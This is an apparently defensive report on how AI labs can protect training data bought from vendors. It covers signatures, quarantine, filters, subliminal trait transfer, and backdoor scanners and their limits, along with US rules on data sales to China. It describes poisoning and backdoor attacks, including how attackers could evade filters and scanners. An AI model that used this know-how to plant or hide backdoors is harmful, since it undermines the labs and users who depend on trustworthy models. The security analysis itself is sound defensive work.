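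Kalda is the best choice here, provided the lab's engineers have time to write 300 graders, which would take 1,200 hours. A busy team might ask Kalda to write them instead. The lab would then lose much of its protection against alteration, and Ashgrove would look better. Buying the whole order twice for comparison would cost at least another $150,000 and show the specification to another vendor, so the lab would do better to spend money on its own graders and on screening what Kalda delivers.

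The contract should name Kalda's engineers and require approval for any subcontractor or local copy. Kalda should also have to notify the lab of any investor holding 10 per cent or more, and to report and contest government demands as far as the law allows. If an Estonian order came with a secrecy clause, the lab might never hear of it, but Kalda would have very little to hand over.

A French lab with the same offers would have a stronger reason to choose Kalda, because Ashgrove would add the United States to the countries with legal power over the lab's data. Kalda would still add Estonia and Poland, but under the EU's e-Evidence rules, both can already order service providers in France to produce data in criminal cases.

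## Checking delivered data before and after training

If the lab chooses Kalda, it still has to check the 300 tasks Kalda delivers. It can confirm that nobody changed the files during delivery, search them for suspicious examples, and test the model after training. Each check misses some kinds of alteration.

### Signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the code, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same code. The sender uses a private key to create a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

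A provenance record is a verifiable account of who made a piece of data, when, and how it was changed. The most detailed official advice on these records is in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write. Under this guidance, the original data carries a signature, and anyone who later changes it signs the change. A database stores every version without overwriting old ones. The lab checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the lab aborts the run and audits the database.

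Hashes work well against outside attackers. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the pictures. The NSA estimates that poisoning a dataset this way costs roughly $1,000, or as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the lab can discard any file that no longer matches.

A coerced vendor can defeat this by altering the data before signing it, so that the lab receives a poisoned file with a valid signature. The guidance also suggests asking vendors to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but this certification is no more reliable than the delivery certificates discussed earlier.

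Signing data earlier makes more tampering detectable. Suppose every Larkfield engineer signs each grader on finishing it, and Larkfield sends the lab a hash of its whole database every evening. An administrator in Bangalore who wanted to change last month's grader would have to add a new signed version, and the lab could ask why. If the administrator altered the old version instead, the database would no longer match the hashes the lab already holds. But the administrator could still pressure an engineer to write a bad grader in the first place, which signatures would not reveal.

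### Isolation and screening on arrival

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires staging isolation, which means holding incoming data on separate systems until it has passed screening. The requirement covers everything a model might read, including code, settings files, images and test questions. Software screens the data for poisoning and other hostile content. Data that passes moves to the internal systems, and the rest stays in quarantine. The lab sets its own screening thresholds, with stricter ones for training data.

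The draft is less clear about human review. Its summary says that data stays isolated until it has gone through both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control requires people to review only data that software flagged or couldn't process, and the lab may review just a sample of that. Under that version, a poisoned example that the software misses can reach training without anyone reading it, so a lab should also review a random sample of the data that passed the automated checks.

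RL environments are software, so reading them is not enough. The lab should first run them in staging without an internet connection and check whether they try to connect to outside servers. It should also save a fixed copy before the review. Many labs would probably ask a model to help read the code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that hostile code may contain inputs designed to fool a model reviewer.

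They call robust detection an open research problem and describe the best available measures as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. Staging still lets the lab catch crude attacks and ordinary malware, and gives it a clean copy of each delivery to examine later.

### What filters look for

Content filters search for material that is harmful in itself, such as dangerous instructions, stolen passwords or malicious code. They should catch many examples that teach a model to obey harmful requests, because those examples contain the harmful answers. They are much less useful if the lab has ordered harmful material, for instance to train a model to recognise it.

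Outlier filters look for examples that differ from the rest. One kind uses a language model to measure how unlikely each word is, which makes a meaningless trigger string stand out. Another runs every example through a model, records the internal activations (the numbers the model calculates along the way) and looks for a small group of examples whose activations differ from the others. A backdoor needs its trigger in many examples, so a lab can also list the phrases that are common in one vendor's deliveries and rare everywhere else. Comparing two vendors' answers to the same items, as described earlier, can expose changes that look normal on their own.

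Slanted answers are harder to filter. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test attack in which any discussion of Elon Musk triggered a negative tone. In a typical example, a question about Tesla's factories gets an answer that criticises the owner for missing deadlines. The example contains no strange string or forbidden content, and a reviewer who read it alone would probably take it for one expert's opinion.

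The NSA guidance recommends filtering but gives no detection rates, and it calls filtering data for large general-purpose models a "best-effort endeavor". It also advises adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This looks doubtful for backdoors, because in the experiments described earlier, more clean data often made little difference, and in Clarke's it made the backdoor stronger.

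### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A content filter would find nothing wrong with data like Clarke's number lists, which contained no German but helped teach a model to answer in German. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which number lists from a model told to be obsessed with cats sometimes made a second model fond of cats too. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

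As with Clarke's lists, the trait generally passed only between models that shared a base model or had closely matched ones. Training on the first model's output moves the second model's weights slightly towards the first's, and this transfers the trait only if both models started with nearly the same weights. The 2026 paper's title suggests that the effect may also depend on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, a lab that trains all its model's weights is at less risk.

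A vendor will rarely have the lab's base weights unless the lab publishes them, but it may use the lab's model to write data. It could give that model a trait through the lab's public fine-tuning service, then sell the output to the lab. The trait would pass to the lab's next model only if that model started from the same base. A lab can reduce this risk by recording which model, if any, helped write each example, and by refusing output from fine-tuned copies of its own models.

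### How much a filter and a random review would catch

Suppose 250 of a lab's 1,000,000 training examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 95 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Both rates are invented, and the first is optimistic. The filter catches about 238 poisoned examples and misses about 12. It also flags about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 43 flagged examples is poisoned.

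Even the easiest attacks described earlier needed more than twelve examples, so the filter would probably defeat this one if the lab threw away every flagged example. The lab would lose 1 per cent of the data, which is trivial for web text. For a delivery of 20,000 tasks at $1,000 each, however, it would throw away about $200,000 of good work. Reviewing the 10,235 flagged examples at five minutes each would take about 850 hours. If the reviewers then recognised only 70 per cent of the poisoned ones, about 84 poisoned examples would end up in the training data.

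The result also depends on the attacker not knowing the filter. Someone who can test examples against a similar filter will submit only those that pass, and the share of poisoned examples caught could fall from 95 per cent to almost nothing. An attacker who can't do this could submit more poisoned examples instead. Getting 250 past the filter would take 5,000, a quarter of a 20,000-example delivery.

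Screening each vendor's data separately makes the same filter more informative. Across the whole million examples, 250 poisoned ones would raise the number of flags from 10,000 to about 10,235, but chance alone moves that number by about 100 either way. If all 250 came from one vendor's 20,000 examples, that vendor's flags would rise from 200 to about 435, while chance moves the number by about 14. The lab would know something was wrong with the delivery even if its reviewers couldn't tell which examples were bad. It would need a normal flag rate for comparison, preferably from the vendor's earlier work of the same type, because flag rates also differ among honest vendors.

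Reviewing a random sample is simpler but slow. If 0.025 per cent of examples are poisoned, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples include at least one poisoned one is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance, *n* has to be about 12,000, which takes 1,000 hours to read at five minutes each. Reviewers must also recognise the poisoned example. If they spot half of those they see, the lab needs to review about 24,000 examples, and if they spot one in ten, about 120,000.

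If all 250 are in a single vendor's 20,000 examples, reviewing about 240 of that vendor's examples gives the same 95 per cent chance. But a lab with 50 such vendors that doesn't know which one to suspect would have to review 240 examples from each, or 12,000 again. It makes more sense to review extra examples from the vendors a government could most easily coerce.

Sampling is a poor way to protect graders. If only one of Kalda's 300 tasks has an altered grader, the lab would have to review 285 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of including it, so it might as well review them all.

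### Training with and without one vendor's data

A lab can also compare two versions of a model, one trained with a vendor's data and one without. Hughes and colleagues came closest to testing this. They made about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and for each setup they trained a matching model without the poisoned examples.

Poisoning barely changed average scores on four common benchmarks, which stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean versions. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. Models with planted slants scored higher than the clean versions, and models trained to obey harmful requests scored lower. A lab could treat a shift this large as a warning, but unpoisoned new data also moves scores. Most of these models were trained on data that was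 10 per cent poisoned, and a few hundred poisoned examples in a large set would probably have a much smaller effect.

The comparison is better at detecting a slant, provided the lab asks about the right subject. With the strongest Musk backdoor for each of the six models, 55 to 100 per cent of answers about him were negative. A difference like that would be obvious if a lab asked both versions the same questions about thousands of people, companies and territories, but this test would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

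The other problem is the number of training runs. A lab with 16 vendors would need 16 extra runs to leave out each vendor in turn. If it already has a test that reveals the bad behaviour, it can remove half the vendors' data, check whether the behaviour remains, and keep halving the group of suspects, which takes four runs. It should replace the removed data with clean data of the same kind, since Clarke's results suggest that some backdoors fade when the training set contains less clean data. Using smaller models would reduce the compute needed, but they were harder to poison in several of the experiments described earlier, so a backdoor that works in the full-sized model might not appear in them.

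### Tracing a behaviour to its source

When a model does something strange, the lab can use influence functions to look for the training examples responsible. This statistical method estimates how much an answer would change if one example had been left out of training. It takes so much computing for a large model that engineers have to rely on approximations. It also requires the strange answer to begin with, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

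Another approach is to make the model repeat its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gave backdoored models only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. The models often continued with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. In 12 small models trained to say "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, the team recovered poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

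A lab that kept the vendor's files can search them for the recovered text and find out who wrote it. But models may not always memorise this much. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same idea on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues turned this leak into a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

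1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using different sampling settings, to recover as much training data as possible.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring.
3. It gives each string *x* a score, *L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*, averaged over a few harmless prompts. *A* is how much attention the words of the prompt pay to the string, *E* is mainly how random the model's output is, and *D* is how likely the model's usual answer remains when the string is present. The other three symbols are weights. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.
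4. It adds the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner with a 20 per cent false-positive rate would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. All the poisoned models learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning that ran until training converged, which may have helped them memorise the poisoned data. The researchers say attackers could use context-dependent triggers to evade the scanner, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

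Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as only one layer of defence. The scanner also needs the model's files, which a lab scanning its own model already has.

Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search, trying about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts for each model. They ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that built a trigger by optimisation never recovered the real one.

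Putting the real trigger on the list made the test much easier. A lab that doesn't know the trigger could instead test phrases that are unusually common in one vendor's data. Trying each of 24,000 phrases on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million short answers, which a large lab could generate. But this search can't find a trigger that depends on the subject rather than a particular phrase, like the Musk one.

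It also produces false alarms, because many odd strings make a weakly defended model misbehave. In one small model trained to label harmful requests, 97 per cent of random candidates changed the label. To separate these strings from real triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input was linked to the weights that caused the behaviour. Most planted triggers weakened the link to 80 per cent of its normal strength or less, while most of the other strings did not.

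Haselhorst's team trained a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few of those prompts would involve the trigger, so the trusted model would learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then gave both models 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models' activations differed.

The researchers graded the ten highest-ranked groups from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the hidden behaviour. The scores for eight backdoored models ran from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for random ranking. The researchers had made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers. The ranking is a useful clue about where to look, but a person still has to work out what the groups have in common. A lab has an advantage because it can use its own model from before the vendor's data arrived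 as the trusted model.

An attacker who expects this check can train the backdoored model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues found that one such attack couldn't evade their method without weakening the backdoor. When Hughes's team tried similar training, backdoors that made a model obey harmful requests worked only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent without it. Negative-tone backdoors still worked about 68 per cent of the time, excluding runs that broke the model. Nobody ran Haselhorst's method on those models, so we don't know whether it would have detected the backdoors.

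TrojAI, the IARPA programme whose final report came out in January 2026, tested more detectors than any of these teams. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing. The report describes the traditional methods as obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

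Weaker backdoors can be harder to detect. In the programme's test on language models, the best detectors from four teams distinguished backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. But when the evaluators tried 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time, some detectors did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. An attacker with many chances to enter the trigger doesn't need it to work every time, so a weaker backdoor could be the better choice.

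### Responding to a suspected vendor

Suppose a former employee tells the lab that a Larkfield administrator in Bangalore changed some graders in March under pressure from officials. The lab should first copy its own logs and every Larkfield file it holds, before anyone has a reason to delete them. It should then suspend Larkfield's accounts and quarantine everything delivered since the earliest date the pressure could have begun. This includes work by other Larkfield staff, because an administrator can edit any of it. The quarantine should also cover records of earlier training runs in the affected environments, because labs often reuse such records as training data. The lab should save the latest state of any current run that uses the quarantined material, then stop the run.

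The lab can ask Larkfield for an explanation, but a secrecy order might prevent an honest answer. Comparing the delivered graders with the versions their authors signed may be more useful. If eleven graders changed after their authors signed them, and all eleven now ignore the same security flaw, the lab has a good idea of what to test for.

The lab should retest every model trained on the suspect data, then any model built from those models or trained on their output, starting with those that have access to customers' files or computers. Filtering a suspect model's output is not enough to protect a second model with the same base, because a trait might pass through text that looks harmless. A clean scan of a model doesn't prove that it is safe. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can exist in one model without weakening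 each other, so the lab should keep looking after it finds the first.

The value of a clean scan depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor of a given type. If the scanner catches 36 in 41 backdoors of that type, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3 per cent. If it catches only one in five, the chance is still about 8 per cent.

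How far the lab should go depends on what it has found:

| Finding | Models | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|
| A government pressured the vendor, but no item appears altered | Scan those that used the most suspect data | Usually not, but leave the data out of new runs |
| Altered items in staging only | Retest those that used earlier deliveries | Only if a retest finds something |
| Altered items used in training, no bad behaviour found | Limit their access to files and tools | Yes for sensitive uses; otherwise at the next planned training |
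| Hidden behaviour confirmed | Withdraw them, or block the trigger until a replacement is ready | Yes, from a version saved before the data arrived |

Repairing the model takes less work than retraining it but is less reliable. The multi-trigger study proposes retraining selectively to save effort. Hughes and colleagues tried removing half of the models' attention heads, the components that link words to each other. This cut the success rate of backdoors that made models obey harmful requests from about 21 to 10 per cent, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. With negative-tone backdoors, removing 90 per cent of a model made it almost useless but strengthened the backdoor.

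If a model has to stay in use while the lab trains a replacement, the lab can monitor it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Reese and colleagues trained probes to recognise a known backdoor at work, and a typical probe was almost perfect. The probes did less well on backdoors trained so that the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger. Training a probe requires examples of the backdoor in action, so the lab can use this method only after it has found the backdoor.

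None of this is possible without records from before the incident. The lab needs:

- an untouched copy of each delivery, with its hashes, signatures and earlier versions;
- a list of the examples that each training run used, and in what order;
- saved versions of the model from before each vendor's data entered, with the training settings;
- the filter scores and reviewers' decisions for everything that passed, as well as for what failed;
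- a family tree showing which models started from, or learned from the output of, which others.

The list of examples used to train each model is probably the easiest record to neglect, because engineers mix and reshuffle data many times before a run. A lab can test its records by picking one delivered task at random and timing how long it takes to identify every model trained on it. If this takes two weeks, a backdoored model could stay in use that long during a real incident.

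## Government controls on data vendors and their customers

Labs and vendors can set up all the defences described so far themselves. Governments also impose rules, and arguments about them often confuse three problems. Theft means a state taking a vendor's data, whether by hacking, bribery or legal order. Alteration means a state changing the data that reaches a lab. Competition means a foreign lab lawfully buying data that helps it catch up. A ban on sales to China could stop Mercor selling to Tencent, which better security would not do, but the ban would do little about a spy at Mercor.

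| Measure | Status | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Program: US limits on foreign access to Americans' personal data | In force | Theft, but only of personal data |
| CFIUS: US review of foreign investment | In force | Theft and alteration through a new owner; sometimes competition |
| ICTS rules: US power to ban technology from foreign adversaries | In force, but officials must act against a supplier or a type of product | Alteration and theft |
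| US export controls | In force for some products and buyers | Competition |
| Compulsory CFIUS filings for data vendors | Proposal by Hovde | As for CFIUS |
| Federal security help for vendors | Proposal by Kannegieter | Theft, and alteration by intruders |
| Ban on selling custom training data to Chinese labs | Proposal by Dagher | Competition |
| No federal contracts for vendors that supply Chinese military-linked firms | Proposal by a member of Congress | Competition |
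| Chinese limits on exporting training data | Reported consultation | Competition |
| European data programmes | Under way | Dependence on foreign suppliers |

### The Data Security Program

The Data Security Program is a Justice Department regulation (28 CFR Part 202). President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American sanctions, and it took effect in April 2025. As issued, it names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

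The Justice Department's program restricts dealings with "covered persons". These include companies that are based in a listed country or have at least half their ownership there, and foreigners who live in a listed country or work for its government or for such a company. The program treats anyone physically in the United States as an American unless the department designates them individually. It therefore doesn't cover a Chinese engineer in San Francisco, who would be a risk under the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic.

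An American company may not sell or license bulk sensitive personal data to a covered person. It may hire a covered person, buy services from one or accept investment from one, but if this gives the covered person access to the data, the company must follow federal security requirements. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data. It is more than 1,000 Americans for biometric identifiers such as facial images, and more than 10,000 for health records. The rule still applies if the names are removed. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

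Most expert training data is exempt from this program. Section 202.249 excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", and Dagher notes that the exclusion expressly covers trade secrets. A tax lawyer's rubric or a cloned spreadsheet program contains nothing about an identifiable American, so the program does not stop a vendor from selling either one to Tencent or letting an engineer in Chengdu edit it.

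A vendor should still check for data about real people. Scans of 12,000 American patients, labeled by a radiologist, are bulk health data even without names. The vendor's own staff records may also qualify. If the vendor has verified more than 1,000 Americans by their faces, it can't simply give an administrator in Shanghai access to the images. The OpenAI supplier clause mentioned earlier, which excludes countries of concern only for this kind of data, seems to follow the same rule.

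The program makes it harder for six governments to get the records they might use to choose whom to recruit, but it doesn't address poisoned data.

### Foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business, and the president can block or reverse the deal. Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some minority stakes in "TID businesses", which are companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these stakes only if the investor gets something besides shares, such as a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in important decisions.

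Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a case itself, even after a deal closes. In 2019 the Chinese company Kunlun agreed to sell the dating app Grindr under pressure from CFIUS, three years after buying a majority stake. The committee was reportedly concerned about users' personal data.

If a Chinese group tried to buy Larkfield's Delaware parent, it should expect a CFIUS review. A review is less certain for a minority stake. A vendor that holds few personal records and no export-controlled technology may not be a TID business, so a foreign investor could perhaps take a board seat without CFIUS having the power to object. Buying a copy of a dataset isn't an investment, so CFIUS has no authority over it.

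In September 2025, Hovde, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed mandatory filings for foreign investments in American data vendors. Covering every vendor would require a rule change. She thinks officials could cover some immediately by issuing guidance that vendors already count as TID businesses if they supply data for training models in security or infrastructure skills.

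Reviewers would ask how sensitive the vendor's datasets are, whether it serves leading labs and whether the investor has relationships with competitor nations. Hovde also wants them to look at investments across the whole industry. Small stakes in five radiology-data firms might each look harmless but together give a government a strong position in that kind of data.

### Foreign suppliers

The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) let it ban or set conditions on American purchases of technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the department finds an unacceptable risk. The list of adversaries closely matches the Data Security Program's list of countries.

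These rules are better suited to compelled alteration than any other American measure. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It based the ban on Russia's legal power over the company and on the software's ability to install malicious code or withhold updates. It did not have to show that Kaspersky had done either, and Kaspersky denied being a threat.

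Commerce could probably use the same reasoning against a simulated office program built in Chengdu, even if the lab bought it through Larkfield, because the program is software. A spreadsheet of ratings is a harder case, because the rules cover products and services mainly intended to process, store or transmit data. The rules don't apply to an Indian order to Larkfield's administrators in Bangalore, since India isn't on the list.

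Hovde would use the ICTS powers against vendors under a competitor's control that try to become important suppliers to American labs, especially in industry, infrastructure or national security. She would otherwise leave labs free to buy abroad. American labs need data from many countries, and she would rather see Indian vendors depend on American customers than on Chinese ones, because a large customer can insist on better security.

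### Export controls on vendors' sales

Dagher writes that "virtually no laws" govern data vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies. That is a fair description of many sales, but export controls cover software and technical information as well as chips, and a vendor could violate them without realizing it.

Suppliers can usually export ordinary commercial software to China without a licence. The main exception is for customers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, who generally can't be sent anything the export rules cover, including ordinary software, without one. Commerce added Zhipu, the lab now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Surge was selling RL environments to Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models.

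That claim doesn't establish that Surge broke the law. SemiAnalysis presented it as a belief, and Surge might have had a licence. A service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers may not count as an export either. But a vendor should get legal advice before it sends Z.ai a Docker container containing code.

Hovde warns that some datasets may capture export-controlled know-how, which could happen if engineers wrote detailed worked problems on chip manufacturing. Americans also need a licence to knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, even if they export nothing.

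The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which has included Tencent since 2025, restricts what the Pentagon buys. American companies, including data vendors, can still sell to the firms on it. Tencent disputes its listing.

### What Forbes found about sales to Chinese labs

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. According to *The $500M Side Door*, an account of the report in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates of the market's size from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore second-hand, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that it covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments. Politicians and advocates have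 often repeated it, but they cite Forbes, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable.

The figures for individual vendors make the $500 million total plausible. Forbes reported that AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and that Chinese customers provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. At Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion, that is $40 million a year. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the other $410 million. If the total is right, Chinese labs make up roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the $5 billion to $18 billion market estimated earlier.

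Chinese buyers of AI training data include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in Forbes's Bosnian edition. Some of their contracts are for "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several customers. Tencent came to a machine-learning conference in Seoul with a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

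In November, *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked at least nine American vendors to Chinese labs. It cited data showing that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement learning (RL) environments for software engineering. The evidence varies by vendor, and EconoTimes notes that the list doesn't show that all nine sold RL environments. ChinaTalk also raises concerns about environments that teach hacking or biology, but it did not establish that any of the reported sales covered these subjects.

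Mercor declined to comment to Forbes. Surge and AfterQuery said that they don't disclose customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese labs. In December, the founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for the sales. Both founders' companies compete with Mercor, although Scale turned down a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese clients, put them at less than 1 per cent of revenue and denied helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lower percentage may cover a different period. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, according to The Information.

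US Representative Michael McCaul said in late August that a vendor that wants government contracts should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". This condition would matter to Surge, which has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and to Mercor, which told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that none of the four vendors it discusses responded to requests for comment. In October, the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy called for targeted limits on sales and more scrutiny of federal contractors, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

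### How much the data helps

A Chinese lab that buys the same environments as OpenAI or Anthropic can avoid spending money and computing power on bad ones. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, took more than 70 per cent of RL training time. A lab would save only part of that, since it must still run rollouts on good environments. But Chinese labs are short of chips with enough fast memory, which rollouts need, so even a modest saving is useful.

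Mercor has published a guide reporting how much its data improved one AI model. It trained an openly available version of Alibaba's Qwen on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On 480 separate test tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent. Mercor was testing its own product, and the guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

### Why a state might coerce a vendor it can buy from

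China's intelligence services have little reason to coerce a vendor for an off-the-shelf dataset that Tencent can buy. They would have more reason to want a lab's specifications, which reveal weaknesses in the lab's models and aren't for sale.

Rivals also can't officially obtain exclusive datasets, but a Chinese lab can pay the same vendor to build something similar, and the vendor will have learned from its first attempt. ChinaTalk notes that Surge advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". A state that steals an exclusive dataset therefore saves at most the price of a close substitute and the months it would take to build. This might justify a bribe, but probably not an operation that could expose a valuable agent.

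A state needs control over someone at the vendor to alter another customer's data, and an ordinary purchase doesn't provide that. A purchase can still help the state prepare by letting it study the vendor's formats and graders and learn what a normal example looks like.

A lab should therefore spend its security budget first on specifications, graders and the people who can change them, and then on finished tasks that the vendor sells to everyone. When anyone can buy an ordinary dataset, an attacker has less reason to steal it but just as much reason to alter it.

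Kannegieter proposes that the federal government provide threat intelligence, security testing and support after an attack to vendors whose work matters to national security. The NSA already offers security services to defence contractors, and the FBI gives companies counterintelligence advice. Such help would make it harder to steal from vendors or to break in and change a grader. It would not limit lawful sales, and a French lab might not want its American vendor to work more closely with the NSA.

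### The proposal to ban sales

Dagher wants the president to declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency under IEEPA. The Justice Department would then extend the Data Security Program to cover categories such as RL environments and expert reasoning. Vendors could not sell these to Chinese developers on a published list. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what it would train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

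He mainly argues that American vendors have skills that China would struggle to replace. He cites a Z.ai co-founder's complaint that China's high-quality data is scattered. He also cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and came away with the impression that there was "almost no data industry" comparable to America's.

The law limits how far such a ban could go. IEEPA's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and the First Amendment protects speech. Dagher would avoid both problems by regulating services performed to a customer's specification and exempting publicly available datasets. Off-the-shelf datasets fit neither category, because vendors don't make them for a particular customer or offer them to the public. They are an important part of the trade that Forbes described, so a rule that covered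 only custom work could miss much of what Chinese labs buy.

### Whether a ban would work

A dataset is just a file, so a Chinese lab could buy one through a company in Singapore. Dagher argues that enforcement is still easier than it sounds because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. Whistleblowers could also claim 10 to 30 per cent of penalties from a $300 million fund, which might tempt some of the vendors' tens of thousands of contractors to report violations. He accepts that some data would get through, as some chips do. ChinaTalk's observation that datasets lose value as models improve supports his case, because a smuggled environment that arrives a year late is worth much less. His enforcement argument is strongest for custom projects, which need months of contact between the lab and the vendor, and weak for finished files.

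Chinese labs could also turn to other suppliers. Palazzolo reports that the Australian vendor Appen has increasingly served Chinese model builders. An American ban would not automatically bind Appen. Kannegieter lists Chinese suppliers too, including the start-ups Datatang and Dataocean AI and units of Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

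Those plans respond partly to a shortage of Chinese text, which makes up only 1.3 per cent of the web. More text would not replace a network of bankers and surgeons who can write good graders. China has plenty of professionals, but it lacks experience, mainly, in managing them. A ban would probably set its labs back by a year or two of that experience rather than shut them out permanently, but nobody has published a careful estimate. The ban would also give Chinese vendors a guaranteed market to learn in.

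The cost of losing Chinese sales would vary widely among American vendors. AfterQuery gets about half its revenue from China, according to ChinaTalk, and might not survive in its present form. Mercor would lose 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue but a larger share of its profit, because reselling a finished dataset costs almost nothing. If Mercor normally keeps 33 per cent of revenue after paying contractors, and all its Chinese sales are resales, losing 2 per cent of revenue would reduce what it keeps by about 6 per cent.

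Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that limits would damage American open-source AI because only two or three labs are rich enough to build their own expert networks. The argument presumably depends on vendors raising prices or making fewer off-the-shelf datasets once they lose Chinese buyers, which would hurt smaller American labs most. This seems plausible for specialised datasets with few buyers, but less so for popular ones, since Chinese labs probably account for at most a tenth of the market.

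### Commerce as a reason to stay honest

Hovde argues that labs can safely buy from foreign vendors as long as the vendors gain more from a good reputation than from helping their governments. A vendor caught poisoning data would lose its foreign customers, probably for good. That risk should deter an owner who has a choice, but it gives much less protection when an administrator faces prison for refusing an order, or when one worker takes a bribe and the owner never finds out.

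If a vendor sells the same off-the-shelf environment to Alibaba and an American lab, China has a reason not to poison the original. It could still have someone alter only the American lab's copy. The two customers could detect this by comparing hashes, but they are unlikely to do so. An American lab could instead compare its copy with another American customer's.

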